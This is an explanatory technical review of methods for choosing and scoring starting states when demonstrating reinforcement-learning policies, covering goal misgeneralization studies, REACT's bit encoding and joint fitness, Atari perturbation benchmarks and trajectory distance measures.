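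The agent that preferred the yellow gem may not have cared more about colour than shape, though that was the obvious reading. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem and so appeared to prefer shape. Their explanation is that an agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel went for green things, and one that had learned through the red channel went for red things. Which channel it used could depend only on the random numbers used in training.

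They also found flaws in the original test. Shrinking the images for the agent had made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, which could account for part of the 89%. In the simplified maze, an agent on its way to a line stepped on an invisible object in about 20% of runs. An observer needs a base rate like this to know how likely an agent is to touch an object it doesn't care about.

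Unusual starts tell an observer much only if behaviour from some of them helps predict behaviour from others. The best evidence that it often does comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran each pair 100 times. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as a function of the difference between their scores. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.7% of the time.

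What an observer learns from one agent carries over less well to other agents. Shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, the opposite of what one would expect from the gem result. Their agents also kept some attraction to features of the first object after a second stage of training in which those features brought no reward. Someone who knew only the final training task would have no reason to suspect this attraction, and would need a starting state that includes the first object to see it.

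### Choosing runs for a particular observer

If how much a run tells an observer depends on what they already believe, it makes sense to model the observer and pick the runs that would change those beliefs most usefully. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) did this for a simulated self-driving car. The car's objective was a weighted sum of features such as its distance from another car, its acceleration and how much it turned. People had to learn the car's driving style, which amounts to learning the weights $\theta$.

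The researchers generated 21,216 situations on a three-lane road with one other car, varying where that car started, how fast it went, whether it later changed speed, and whether the robot car had to merge or drive on. Most were uninformative, since a car with nobody near it drives the same way whatever its priorities. The modelled observer starts with a range of possible weights and updates them after watching trajectories $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$:

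$$P(\theta\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\xi_i\mid\theta).$$

At each step, the program added the situation that most raised the probability of the true weights, up to ten in all.

The result then depends on $P(\xi\mid\theta)$, which models how people judge whether a trajectory fits a set of weights. A perfect reasoner would discard any weights for which the trajectory was not exactly optimal, so a single example was enough. Real people can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tested several models of imperfect observers. The best one discarded a set of weights only if its optimal trajectory was visibly far from the one shown.

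They recruited 191 people online to compare these models. After seeing the examples, each person viewed six new situations and picked the car's trajectory from four options. The scoring rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized it in wrong ones. The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (0.03). Examples chosen for the best imperfect observer worked significantly better than the single example chosen for the perfect reasoner, but not significantly better than eight situations picked at random, which a further group of 33 recruits saw.

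This appeared to happen because people over-generalized. Those who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, did worse on merging behind than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until the set covered all eight driving strategies, and tested this on 63 more recruits. Coverage combined with the observer model beat the random situations ($p=0.049$), but coverage with randomly chosen examples did not ($p=0.159$). The first result barely passes the usual 0.05 threshold, with no correction for the number of comparisons, so it is modest support for modelling the observer, and the second is a reason not to rely on variety alone.

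### Where the argument is weak

Huang and colleagues could calculate what an observer would learn from each example because they had written the car's objective. An analyst studying an unfamiliar policy has no true weights to aim for, and often no list of candidates. REACT uses diversity as a substitute. Altmann and colleagues argued in 2024 that a path covering more of the available states reveals more about behaviour, and their 2025 paper treats the whole joint fitness as a surrogate for interpretability.

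Diversity can fail as a substitute for information because the two depend on different comparisons. REACT's global diversity compares the runs that one policy produces from different starts, while the information in a run depends on how rival descriptions of the policy differ in what they predict from the same start. Ten runs that approach the target from ten directions are very diverse, but each may be exactly what the observer expected. Altmann and colleagues maintain that even a set of purely optimal runs makes a policy easier to interpret if the runs are far enough apart. This is true up to a point, since such a set rules out the idea that the agent has learned only one route, but two or three directions are enough to show that, and more add little.

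Varied starting states can reveal behaviour that no current description explains, because choosing them doesn't require a list of candidate descriptions. Nobody studying the gem began with the idea that the agent looks for things in the green channel, and a start chosen to separate colour from shape could not have confirmed a description nobody had thought of. It seems best to run the varied starts first, write down the descriptions that still fit, and then build a starting state for which they predict different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall.

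Unusual starts can also mislead people about usual behaviour. Suppose 98% of a robot's episodes begin in ordinary states, where it fails 1% of the time, and 2% begin in rare ones, where it fails 60% of the time. Ten demonstrations from rare starts would show about six failures. The robot's real failure rate is

$$0.98\times 0.01 + 0.02\times 0.60 \approx 0.022,$$

or about one episode in 45. A viewer who took the demonstrations as typical would be wrong by a factor of 27. Given how readily Huang and colleagues' participants assumed that the car always did what they had seen it do, many viewers probably would. Yet the rare starts account for over half of this robot's failures, so leaving them out would be a mistake too.

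Viewers may mistake a set of runs from unusual starts for a representative sample of the agent's behavior. An analyst can prevent this by saying how likely each start is, even with a rough label such as "about one episode in 500 begins like this", and by showing some ordinary runs alongside. But the analyst may not know the frequencies, particularly before the agent is in use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* recommends writing down a guess about the states the agent will start from. If the analyst knows nothing about them, the guess gives equal weight to every state the agent can reach. If conditions will probably stay close to those of training, it covers only states within some distance of the familiar ones. The guess may be wrong, but viewers can see it and disagree with it. How much the unusual runs help also depends on what the viewer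 has to predict. *Explaining robot policies* (2021) found them more effective when conditions after training differed from those during it.

Chaos is another problem for the argument. A shift in the starting state too small to see can turn a good run into a bad one, as it does with Young and Pugeault's walking robots. An observer then learns almost nothing from a demonstration about how the agent behaves from nearby starts.

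An analyst can still learn about the neighbourhood of a starting state by running many slightly displaced copies of it. Whether a chaotic walker is still upright at step 300 may be quite predictable, even though nobody can predict where it will put its foot. If 20 copies drawn at random from the neighbourhood all stay upright, the failure rate there is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. If 11 stay upright and nine fall, the observer learns that the outcome is close to a coin toss, which no single clip could have shown. Viewers need to watch only one of the runs, with the count written beside it, so the demonstration set takes up no more room than it would with a single run.

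## Choosing what to perturb and how far

Before running any episodes, an analyst must decide which parts of the starting state to change and by how much. These decisions limit which faults a search can find. For example, if a policy misbehaves only when the goal is moved, a search that never moves the goal will miss the fault.

### Which parts of the state to change

In most tasks, the experimenter can perturb the agent's position, the goal's position, other objects or the layout of the walls. Langosco and colleagues' scripted trajectories showed that moving the agent and moving the goal can expose different faults.

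Other objects are worth moving even when they seem irrelevant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained on the Atari game Pong that judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. This normally works because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, but the agents do worse when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves.

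Moving the agent and the goal together tests whether the agent's behavior depends on where they are or only on their positions relative to each other. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Asterix, a game in which the player collects cauldrons. If a cauldron is five pixels to the player's right, the player should do the same thing wherever the pair is on the screen. A network that receives absolute coordinates has to learn this separately for each place. When the researchers added the same offset to every object's coordinates, two agents of this kind lost 44% and 50% of their scores. Versions of the same agents that received positions relative to the player lost at most 5%.

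In their 2024 study, Altmann and colleagues varied the positions of both the robot arm's gripper and its target, because the simulator would otherwise have placed the target at random and added chance to every run. In their 2025 study, they fixed the target at the centre and varied only the gripper's position. This makes the paths easier to compare, but a policy that always moved the gripper to the centre, wherever the target was, would look perfect. Such a policy is unlikely here because the target moved around during training, but these demonstrations could not rule it out.

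Altmann and colleagues left changes of layout to future work. REACT compares two trajectories by the straight-line distance between positions, and they expect that other layouts might need a different measure. They suggest Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one sequence into another.

The starting state can include the layout. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) splits the state into a part that changes during the episode and a "context" that the environment sets at the start and then holds fixed. A map of the walls fits naturally into the context. Changes to gravity or scoring alter the rules, so they fall outside the method.

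### What the simulator must allow

The simulator has to let the analyst set the state at step 0. This is simple in a home-made grid world but awkward in Atari games, where the standard research software runs the original closed code. HackAtari, the tool that Blüml and colleagues used, works around this by overwriting the console's memory. It cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, because their positions are not stored in that memory.

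*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games as open code, with all of a game's variables in one readable state. Some of its ready-made modifications change only the start. They place the kangaroo on the second floor, begin a car race in a curve, or leave only one egg to destroy in the game Alien. Many others, such as slower cars or reversed gravity, last the whole episode, so they test something other than the agent's response to a new start.

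Two features of the usual Atari set-up can spoil a chosen start. Agents typically receive the last four frames, so the analyst has to supply earlier frames that match the new state, or objects will appear to jump. Many set-ups also vary the start by having the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps at the beginning of each episode. Unless the analyst turns this off, the enemies will have moved by the time the policy takes over.

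If the environment involves chance, the analyst also needs to control the random seed, the number that determines all later random draws. In JAXtari the seed is part of the state, so copying a state also copies the random draws that follow. Using the same seed for two starts removes one source of difference between the runs, though the draws may affect different events once the runs diverge. Since each start needs several runs, the analyst can use the same list of seeds for every start.

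### States on and off the policy's path

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the possible starts into three groups. On-policy states, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those that the agent meets with more than some small probability $\alpha$ when it follows its policy from its usual start. Reachable states, $S_{\text{reachable}}$, are those that some policy would meet with more than that probability. The other two groups follow by subtraction:

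$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}}\setminus S_{\text{on}},\qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S\setminus S_{\text{reachable}}.$$

Here $S$ contains only states for which the rules say what happens next, so a screen of random pixels does not count.

On REACT's flat board, an agent can walk from the training corner to any other cell, so all 81 positions are reachable. Most are off-policy, because the trained agent goes straight to the target. A board with the target moved is unreachable, because the agent cannot move the target.

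An unreachable state can still be an easy one. Witty and colleagues describe a grid where every move takes the agent one column to the right. The agent can never get to the corner above its starting cell, but from there it could easily reach the goal. Weltevrede and colleagues define reachability similarly, but count a state as reachable if the probability of reaching it is above zero. In their example, a new background colour makes a state unreachable, although the agent should act exactly as before.

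An agent may have visited many off-policy states while exploring during training, so it may do well in them because it has practised there. Practice cannot explain success in an unreachable state, because the agent has never been in one during training.

Witty and colleagues describe three ways to produce off-policy states:

- **Random actions.** The agent plays normally for a while, then takes $k$ random actions before its policy resumes. This works in almost any environment, but the random actions may end the episode or leave the agent in a familiar state.
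- **Human starts.** The agent takes over from a recorded human game. People may play for novelty rather than points, so they can end up in places that no trained agent would go.
- **Agent swaps.** The agent takes over from another trained agent, as in Lan and colleagues' relay test. The two policies have to differ enough for the states to be new.

States produced in these ways are certain to be valid because they arose during play. But they differ from the usual states in many respects at once, so the analyst cannot tell which difference caused a failure. The analyst can avoid this problem by editing the game's hidden state (the positions and other variables that determine the picture), changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. Witty and colleagues also produce unreachable states this way, by adding or removing an object or by changing a value such as an enemy's position.

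### One filled segment in Amidar

Witty and colleagues tested these ideas on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, scores the first time it covers each segment, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. They wrote their own version of the game, in which they could edit any of these elements. They then trained a deep Q-network until its reward levelled off after about 50 million actions. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

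One pair of runs differed only in whether a single segment was already filled in when play began. Filling it in put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual amount.

They then tested five kinds of edit systematically. For each kind, they also trained a separate agent on the changed starts to find out how much reward was possible there.

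| Change to the start | Amount of change | Reward of an agent trained on such starts, % of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Segment added | One, at a random place | 94 |
| Player moved | Any free tile not next to an enemy | 90 |
| Segments filled in | One to four | 77 |
| Enemy moved along its path | 1 to 20 steps | 74 |
| Enemies removed | One to four | 14 |

The original agent did worst when segments were already filled in or the player started in a different place. It mostly stood still and often died without covering any segments. Agents trained on those starts earned 77% and 90% of the baseline reward, so the difficulty of the starts does not explain the original agent's failure.

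Witty and colleagues took off-policy states from games played by four people, runs by five other agents, and bursts of 10 or 20 random actions. The agent took over after 100 to 900 steps. In the runs they plotted, it survived longer from these states than from the edited ones. It overestimated its future reward from both kinds of state, though its estimates were roughly right in ordinary play. Lan and colleagues' agents gave lower estimates in states where they went on to fail, but an analyst cannot count on a low estimate to warn of failure.

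Training on more varied states helped. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent, from both human and edited starts. Training for longer slightly reduced performance from changed starts, even as it raised the reward from the usual one.

### Fair starts, and newer tests on Atari

A start is fair if it is valid and recoverable, meaning that some policy can do well from it. Validity is usually easy to check, since an invalid start produces no trajectory. Recoverability is harder to check, because although Lan and colleagues' controllable states are recoverable by construction, edited states may not be, so the analyst needs separate evidence for them.

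Training an agent on the changed starts provides such evidence only when the agent succeeds. Removing enemies from Amidar ought to make the game easier, so the 14% in the table more likely reflects failed training than unfair starts. The other percentages are averages, so they may hide starts from which no player could do well. *HackAtari* (2024) reports a similar check, in which agents learned modified Atari games.

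Testing human players is another way to check whether a change makes a game harder. Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a modified version for another 15. Scores rose in 13 games, dipped slightly in one, and fell clearly only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Everyone played the modified version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice, but the changes did not make most of the games harder for people.

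The trained agents did much worse on the same 15 modifications. IMPALA, the best of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance in ten games, and the others lost more. But Blüml and colleagues chose these modifications partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results do not measure how agents cope with a typical change. Across a wider set of about 30 modifications, every type of agent still got worse, but IMPALA's average stayed above expert human level.

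Derstroff and colleagues found a much smaller effect with modifications from the same collection. Their PPO agent, which learned from the screen image, lost only 7%. The two results are hard to compare directly because they trained their agent for a fifth as long, used a partly different set of games, and measured losses against the lowest possible score instead of a random player's. The same agent lost 88% when they trimmed part of the empty border, which shifted the picture but left the game unchanged. An analyst who edits a start therefore needs to check that the edit does not also shift the image.

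Most of these modifications change the rules, so they are only indirect evidence about starting states. One exception effectively changes the starting state by moving the protective shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, a shift players often fail to notice.

JAXtari provides the most recent test. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and then ran them on modified versions. They measured performance by the agent's lead $L$, which is its score minus that of a player who presses buttons at random in the same game. The change from the original game to the modified one is

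$$\text{change} = \frac{L_{\text{mod}}-L_{\text{org}}}{|L_{\text{org}}|}.$$

Suppose the agent scores 500 in the original game and 260 in the modified one, while the random player scores 100 and 60. The agent's lead over the random player falls from 400 to 200, a relative change of −0.5. The relative change was negative for most modifications, including many that made the game easier.

Subtracting the random player's score corrects for starts where points are easier or harder to pick up by accident, but not for how many points are available. For example, if an Alien level starts with one egg left, even a perfect player has less to collect on that level. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. A recording of the run partly avoids this problem, because a viewer can see whether the agent went for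 the last egg.

### How REACT encodes a start

REACT's search works on strings of bits, because it can easily make a new start by flipping a bit or by joining the front of one string to the back of another. Each coordinate has its own $m$ bits, which together spell a whole number $k$ between 0 and $2^m-1$. For a discrete coordinate that runs from $a$ to $b$, the value is

$$x = \left\lfloor \frac{k}{2^m}\,(b-a+1)+a \right\rfloor,$$

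where the brackets mean rounding down. Dividing by $2^m$ gives a fraction that is always below 1, so the result never goes past $b$.

On the flat board, each coordinate has nine possible values, numbered 0 to 8, and REACT uses six bits for each. The string 100101 spells 37. Since $37/64\times 9$ is about 5.2, the agent starts in cell 5 along that axis. Flipping one bit at a time has very uneven effects:

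| Bit flipped | New number | New cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 53 | 7 |
| Third | 45 | 6 |
| Fourth | 33 | 4 |
| Fifth | 39 | 5 |
| Sixth | 36 | 5 |

Flipping one bit does not reliably move the agent a short distance. Two of the six flips leave it where it was, and another moves it five cells to the edge of the board.

The encoding also makes some cells more likely than others in a random draw, because $2^m$ strings do not divide evenly among nine cells. Four bits give 16 strings, so some cells get two strings and are twice as likely to be drawn as cells that get one. Five bits give 32 strings, or three or four per cell, which lowers the ratio to $4/3\approx 1.33$. Six bits give 64 strings, or seven or eight per cell, which lowers it to $8/7\approx 1.14$.

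Altmann and colleagues checked the effect by drawing 81,000 random bit strings at each length from four to eight bits and mapping them to positions. They recommend a length at which no state is more than 1.25 times as likely as another, and they chose six bits because its ratio is 1.14. But that ratio applies to one coordinate, and a position on the board needs two. For each coordinate, only the value 0 gets eight strings, so the corner where both are 0 has $8\times 8=64$ of the 4,096 combined strings, compared with $7\times 7=49$ for most cells. That makes the corner 1.31 times as likely as most cells, slightly above their limit. Seven bits would lower the ratio to 1.15. The difference hardly matters on such a small board, but it grows with each added coordinate.

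For a continuous coordinate, the formula needs no rounding:

$$x = \frac{k}{2^m-1}\,(b-a)+a.$$

The divisor is now $2^m-1$, so that the largest number gives exactly $b$. The robot arm uses nine bits per coordinate, which divide the range into 511 equal steps. If the range is 0.5 units wide, each step is about 0.00098, far smaller than the 0.05 tolerance for reaching the target. The gripper's three coordinates alone allow $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, starts. Flipping the last bit of a coordinate again moves the gripper by one step, and flipping the first bit moves it by about half the range.

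### Bounded and free perturbations

REACT's perturbations are small in that they edit very little of the state, in this case two numbers, but the resulting starts range over the whole board, up to 16 moves from the training corner. Altmann and colleagues chose settings that tend to produce starts further away.

A change that seems trivial to a person can be large for the network. Witty and colleagues compared the activity in their network's last layer in the changed states with its activity in training states. The agent did worst where the two differed most, which included starts with Amidar segments already filled in, a trivial change to a person. An analyst would need access to the network's internal activity to gauge how unfamiliar a start is to the agent, and REACT does not require that access.

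A bounded perturbation keeps the start within a set distance of the usual one. It suits questions about reliability, such as what happens if a technician puts a robot down two centimetres from its mark. The analyst can take the bound from errors measured in practice and draw starts with the same frequencies as those errors, so that the failure rate estimates how often the robot would fail in use. Bounded starts are also more likely to be fair, because they are close to a start from which the agent is known to succeed.

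Perturbations that stay near the training start are poor at showing what else a policy does. On the flat board, only six of the 81 cells lie within two moves of the training corner, counting the corner itself. Demonstrations from those cells might all look alike, and they would miss every failure that begins further away. Free perturbations, which may use any valid start, work better for this, but the analyst has to check that the starts are fair and tell viewers how rare they are.

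REACT can do either without changing its search. For instance, setting $a=0$ and $b=2$ for both coordinates confines the agent to a three-by-three block in one corner. When nobody knows what bound is realistic, the analyst can widen it in stages and record where the behaviour changes, much as Zhou and colleagues did when they moved household objects progressively further from their training positions. A bound on several variables needs a separate limit for each, since a tenth of a radian in a joint and a tenth of a metre on a table are not comparable distances.

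## Scoring trajectories for a set of demonstrations

REACT uses a joint fitness score to choose which trajectories to show. The score depends on where the agent went, how many positions it visited and how certain the policy's action choices were, but not on reward.

### A score without reward

A score based on reward would mostly pick runs in which the agent does well. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank trajectories in this way, by

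$$I_\tau=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\Delta Q(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Here $\Delta Q(s)$ is the gap in estimated future return between the best and worst actions in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is a further weight. Estimated closeness to the goal worked best as the weight. The ranking was tested on runs of a simulated spacecraft lander, collected throughout training so that they included both good and bad landings. The five top-ranked runs averaged 207 points and 319 steps. With $\Delta Q$ alone, the top five averaged 117 points and all ran to the 1,000-step limit.

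This ranking suits Clifford and colleagues' purpose of finding an agent's best run and showing why it beats the alternatives, but it would hide the failures that REACT is meant to reveal. They also concede that the ranking offers less insight into a fully trained agent, because most of its runs are nearly equal in quality.

Altmann and colleagues also use reward to check the finished set. A wide spread of returns would have proved nothing if the search had favoured one. The check is still not fully independent of the search score. On the flat board, a direct run to the target that visits $k$ cells takes $k-1$ steps and earns $50-(k-1)$ points, so any score that favours runs of different lengths will also spread the returns.

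### The parts of the joint fitness

Local diversity is the share of the available positions that one trajectory visits:

$$D_l(\tau)=\frac{|\{s\in\tau\}|}{|S|}.$$

The numerator counts each position once, however often the agent returns to it. On the flat board, the denominator is 81.

To compare two trajectories $U$ and $V$, REACT takes each position in one and finds the nearest position in the other:

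$$d(p,V)=\min_{q\in V}\lVert p-q\rVert_2.$$

It does this in both directions, adds up all the distances and divides by the total number of positions. The result is REACT's version of the one-way distance:

$$\delta(U,V)=\frac{L(U,V)+L(V,U)}{|U|+|V|},\qquad L(U,V)=\sum_{p\in U}d(p,V).$$

The two trajectories can have different lengths. REACT removes consecutive repeats beforehand, so if an agent stands in one cell for 80 steps, that cell counts once.

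Global diversity is the distance from a trajectory $\tau$ to its nearest neighbour among the other trajectories $\mathcal T$, divided by the largest possible distance between two positions, $d_{\max}$:

$$D_g(\tau,\mathcal T)=\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\min_{t\in\mathcal T}\delta(\tau,t).$$

Because only the nearest neighbour counts, an exact copy of another trajectory gets zero.

Certainty is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took:

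$$C_\pi(\tau)=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\pi(a\mid s).$$

The joint fitness combines the three:

$$F(\tau,\mathcal T)=D_g(\tau,\mathcal T)+\min_{t\in\mathcal T}\sqrt{\big(D_l(\tau)-D_l(t)\big)^2+\big(C_\pi(\tau)-C_\pi(t)\big)^2}.$$

The second term is the distance from a trajectory to the nearest other trajectory on a chart with local diversity on one axis and certainty on the other.

### Three runs on a nine-by-nine board

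Take a board with columns and rows numbered 0 to 8 and the goal at column 8, row 0, written (8,0). Three runs reach the goal:

| Run | Route | Positions | Local diversity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | From (0,0) along row 0 | 9 | 9/81 = 0.111 | 0.95 |
| B | From (0,4) along row 4, then down column 8 | 13 | 13/81 = 0.160 | 0.70 |
| C | From (4,0) along row 0 | 5 | 5/81 = 0.062 | 0.93 |

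Start with the distance between A and C. The first four positions of A are 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells from the nearest position of C, and the other five lie on C. Every position of C lies on A. The distances add up to 10, so

$$\delta(A,C)=\frac{10}{9+5}\approx 0.714.$$

Between A and B, the distances from A's positions add up to 26 and those from B's to 42:

$$\delta(A,B)=\frac{26+42}{9+13}\approx 3.09.$$

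Between B and C, the sums are 45.25 and 10. The first isn't a whole number because the left end of row 4 is diagonally across from C:

$$\delta(B,C)=\frac{45.25+10}{13+5}\approx 3.07.$$

The largest possible distance on the board, between opposite corners, is $\sqrt{8^2+8^2}\approx 11.31$. A and C are each other's nearest neighbours, so both have a global diversity of $0.714/11.31\approx 0.063$. B's nearest neighbour is C, so B has a global diversity of $3.07/11.31\approx 0.271$.

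For the second term, the gap between A and C is $\sqrt{0.049^2+0.02^2}\approx 0.053$. B is again closest to C, with a gap of $\sqrt{0.099^2+0.23^2}\approx 0.250$.

| Run | Global diversity | Gap in local diversity and certainty | Joint fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.250 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.12 |

Without C in the set, A's nearest neighbour would be B, and A would score 0.53. Adding C cuts A's score by more than three quarters, although A's own run hasn't changed. This keeps a demonstration set from filling up with slight variations on one route, but an analyst who drops the two lowest-scoring runs together loses the route along row 0 altogether. It is safer to drop one run at a time and rescore the rest, because removing C returns A's score to 0.53.

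Even 0.12 is too high for C. If the policy always takes the same action in the same cell, a run from (4,0) has to repeat the second half of A, so a viewer who has watched A learns nothing from C. The distances from C's positions to A are all zero, which would reveal the repetition, but REACT merges them with the distances from A's positions to C. *Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Similarity Measures* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version of the one-way distance, which averages each direction separately and then takes the mean of the two averages. That gives 1.11 from A to C and 0 from C to A, for a mean of 0.56. REACT's version gives a higher figure because it gives the longer trajectory more weight. An analyst who keeps the two directions separate can spot runs like C and leave them out.

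### Different or extreme?

The score measures how far a trajectory is from its nearest neighbour, and a gap counts the same in either direction. It therefore favours neither high local diversity nor low certainty, although Altmann and colleagues say it favours both. They call the preference for low certainty "counterintuitive" and explain that a less certain agent makes more varied decisions and may fail. If the certainties in the example were 0.70 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.72 for C, every gap and every score would stay the same. B would still score highest, even though it would now be the run in which the policy is most certain.

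The formula is probably better than the description. If the score favoured low certainty, the set could fill up with low-certainty runs and make the policy look less certain than it is. Favouring high local diversity would lower the scores of runs in which the agent stands still, since these visit only one of 81 cells. Altmann and colleagues call such a standstill very interesting behaviour and note that random search doesn't always find it. An analyst who wants low-certainty runs could add $1-C_\pi$ to the score, but should then tell viewers that the selection favours such runs.

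Altmann and colleagues also expect trajectories with higher local diversity to stray further from the optimal path. But A, B and C are all shortest paths, and their local diversities differ only because they start at different distances from the goal. Dividing each run's number of moves by the fewest possible from its starting state would distinguish a detour from a distant start, and would give a value of 1 for all three runs.

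In continuous spaces the number of possible positions is infinite, so Altmann and colleagues divide the number of distinct positions visited by the length of the trajectory instead. But a robot arm hardly ever returns to exactly the same coordinates, so nearly every position counts as new and the ratio is close to 1 whatever the arm does. Splitting the space into small blocks and counting how many the gripper enters would be more informative.

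### Scores that depend on the order of evaluation

The worked example scored each trajectory against both of the others, but REACT scores each one as it arrives, against those already in the set. A gets 0.53 if it arrives after B and before C, but 0.12 if it arrives after C. The first trajectory has nothing to be compared with, so the formula gives it no score.

Scoring on arrival does protect the route along row 0, because whichever of A and C comes first can keep its high score. But scores can go out of date, because the 2024 algorithm scores only the new trajectories in each round of the search. If C gets 0.12 because A is present and the search later drops A, C keeps its low score even though it is now the only run along that row.

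Altmann and colleagues noticed that trajectories from the first batch have an advantage over later ones. They attribute this to tougher competition, since later trajectories have to differ from ones that already count as highly diverse. The order of scoring probably contributes too, because early trajectories are compared with fewer others.

The simplest repair is to rescore the whole set after every round, which is cheap, as ten trajectories form only 45 pairs. Another is to score the set as a whole. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions several measures that do this for groups of policies, including DvD, which uses a determinant. The same idea works for trajectories. Let the similarity of two runs be $k=e^{-\delta}$, which is 1 for identical runs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score for a pair is then

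$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&k\\k&1\end{pmatrix}=1-k^2.$$

The pair A and C scores 0.76 and the pair A and B scores 0.998, regardless of which run came first. In a larger set, one exact duplicate makes the determinant zero.

### What positions leave out

Suppose the board also holds a box, and the policy's behaviour depends on where the box is. In run D, the box is in an unusual place. The agent starts at (7,0), right next to the goal, walks away from it along row 0 to (0,0), and stays there until time runs out. With the flat board's rewards, the agent earns 42 points in run A and loses 100 in run D.

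All eight of D's cells lie on A's route, which has only one other cell, the goal, so the distance between them is 1/17, or about 0.059. If the policy is equally certain in both runs, D scores 0.02 against A. A search that relied on this score would probably discard D, the run a viewer most needs to see, as a copy of A.

Runs A and D go through the same cells in opposite directions, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given cell couldn't produce both on the ordinary flat board. REACT's grid experiments therefore largely avoid this problem, which appears once the starting state includes something besides the agent's position.

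Part of the problem is that the one-way distance ignores the order of positions, a weakness that *A Survey on Trajectory Data Management, Analytics, and Learning* (2020) points out in measures that match points to whole trajectories. Hu and colleagues describe several alternatives. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest of the nearest-neighbour distances instead of their average. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a man walk the whole of one trajectory and his dog the whole of the other, with neither turning back. Dynamic time warping pairs up positions in order, lets one position pair with several in a row, and adds up the distances between pairs. An edit distance, such as the Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements of cells needed to turn one trajectory into the other.

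| Distance | A and C, same route | A and B, different routes | A and D, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACT's one-way distance | 0.71 | 3.09 | 0.06 |
| Hausdorff | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Fréchet | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Dynamic time warping | 10 | 42 | 36 |
| Edit distance | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The Fréchet distance separates D from A but rates C as no closer to A than B is, because both start four cells away from A's start. Averaging avoids this, and *A Survey of Distance-Based Vessel Trajectory Clustering* (2024) adds that it makes the one-way distance less sensitive to noise. Dynamic time warping and the edit distance both keep C close to A and put D far from it. However, dynamic time warping grows with the length of the runs, so it needs dividing by length, and the plain edit distance counts a neighbouring cell as just as different as one across the board. Altmann and colleagues suggest the Levenshtein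 distance for changed layouts, but it would be useful here too.

Walls and holes also make straight-line distance misleading. Two cells on either side of a row of holes may be two units apart on the map, but the agent may need a dozen moves to get from one to the other. Hu and colleagues describe measures for road networks that use the shortest drivable route instead of a straight line, and a grid with obstacles could use the shortest path in the same way.

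None of these changes accounts for speed or posture. A robot's gripper can trace the same path quickly or slowly, with the elbow high or low. To capture such differences, the analyst can describe each run by a short list of numbers, called a behaviour descriptor, and measure the distance between the lists. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) uses two descriptors for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. One records how the visits are spread over the cells, and the other records how often one direction of movement follows another. By the second descriptor, A and C are identical and D is completely different from both. The second descriptor can't distinguish runs that make the same movements in different parts of the board, so the two work best together.

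An algorithm can also build the descriptor. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, turn each pair of state and action into a list of random wave-like features $\phi(s,a)$ and average them over the steps. For a single trajectory, their formula becomes

$$\psi(\tau)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that gives earlier steps more weight. The distance between two such averages approximates a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use it to compare policies, but it would also separate A from D, because the actions are opposite, and two arm movements with different joint angles. The drawback is that every variable counts, including ones no viewer would notice, and a variable in large units can drown out the rest unless the analyst rescales it.

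AURORA, the method in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), learns descriptors from sensor data. The learned descriptors combined several features of the data, and the paper concludes that they can be more general than hand-written ones if the sensors record more than the hand-written ones use.

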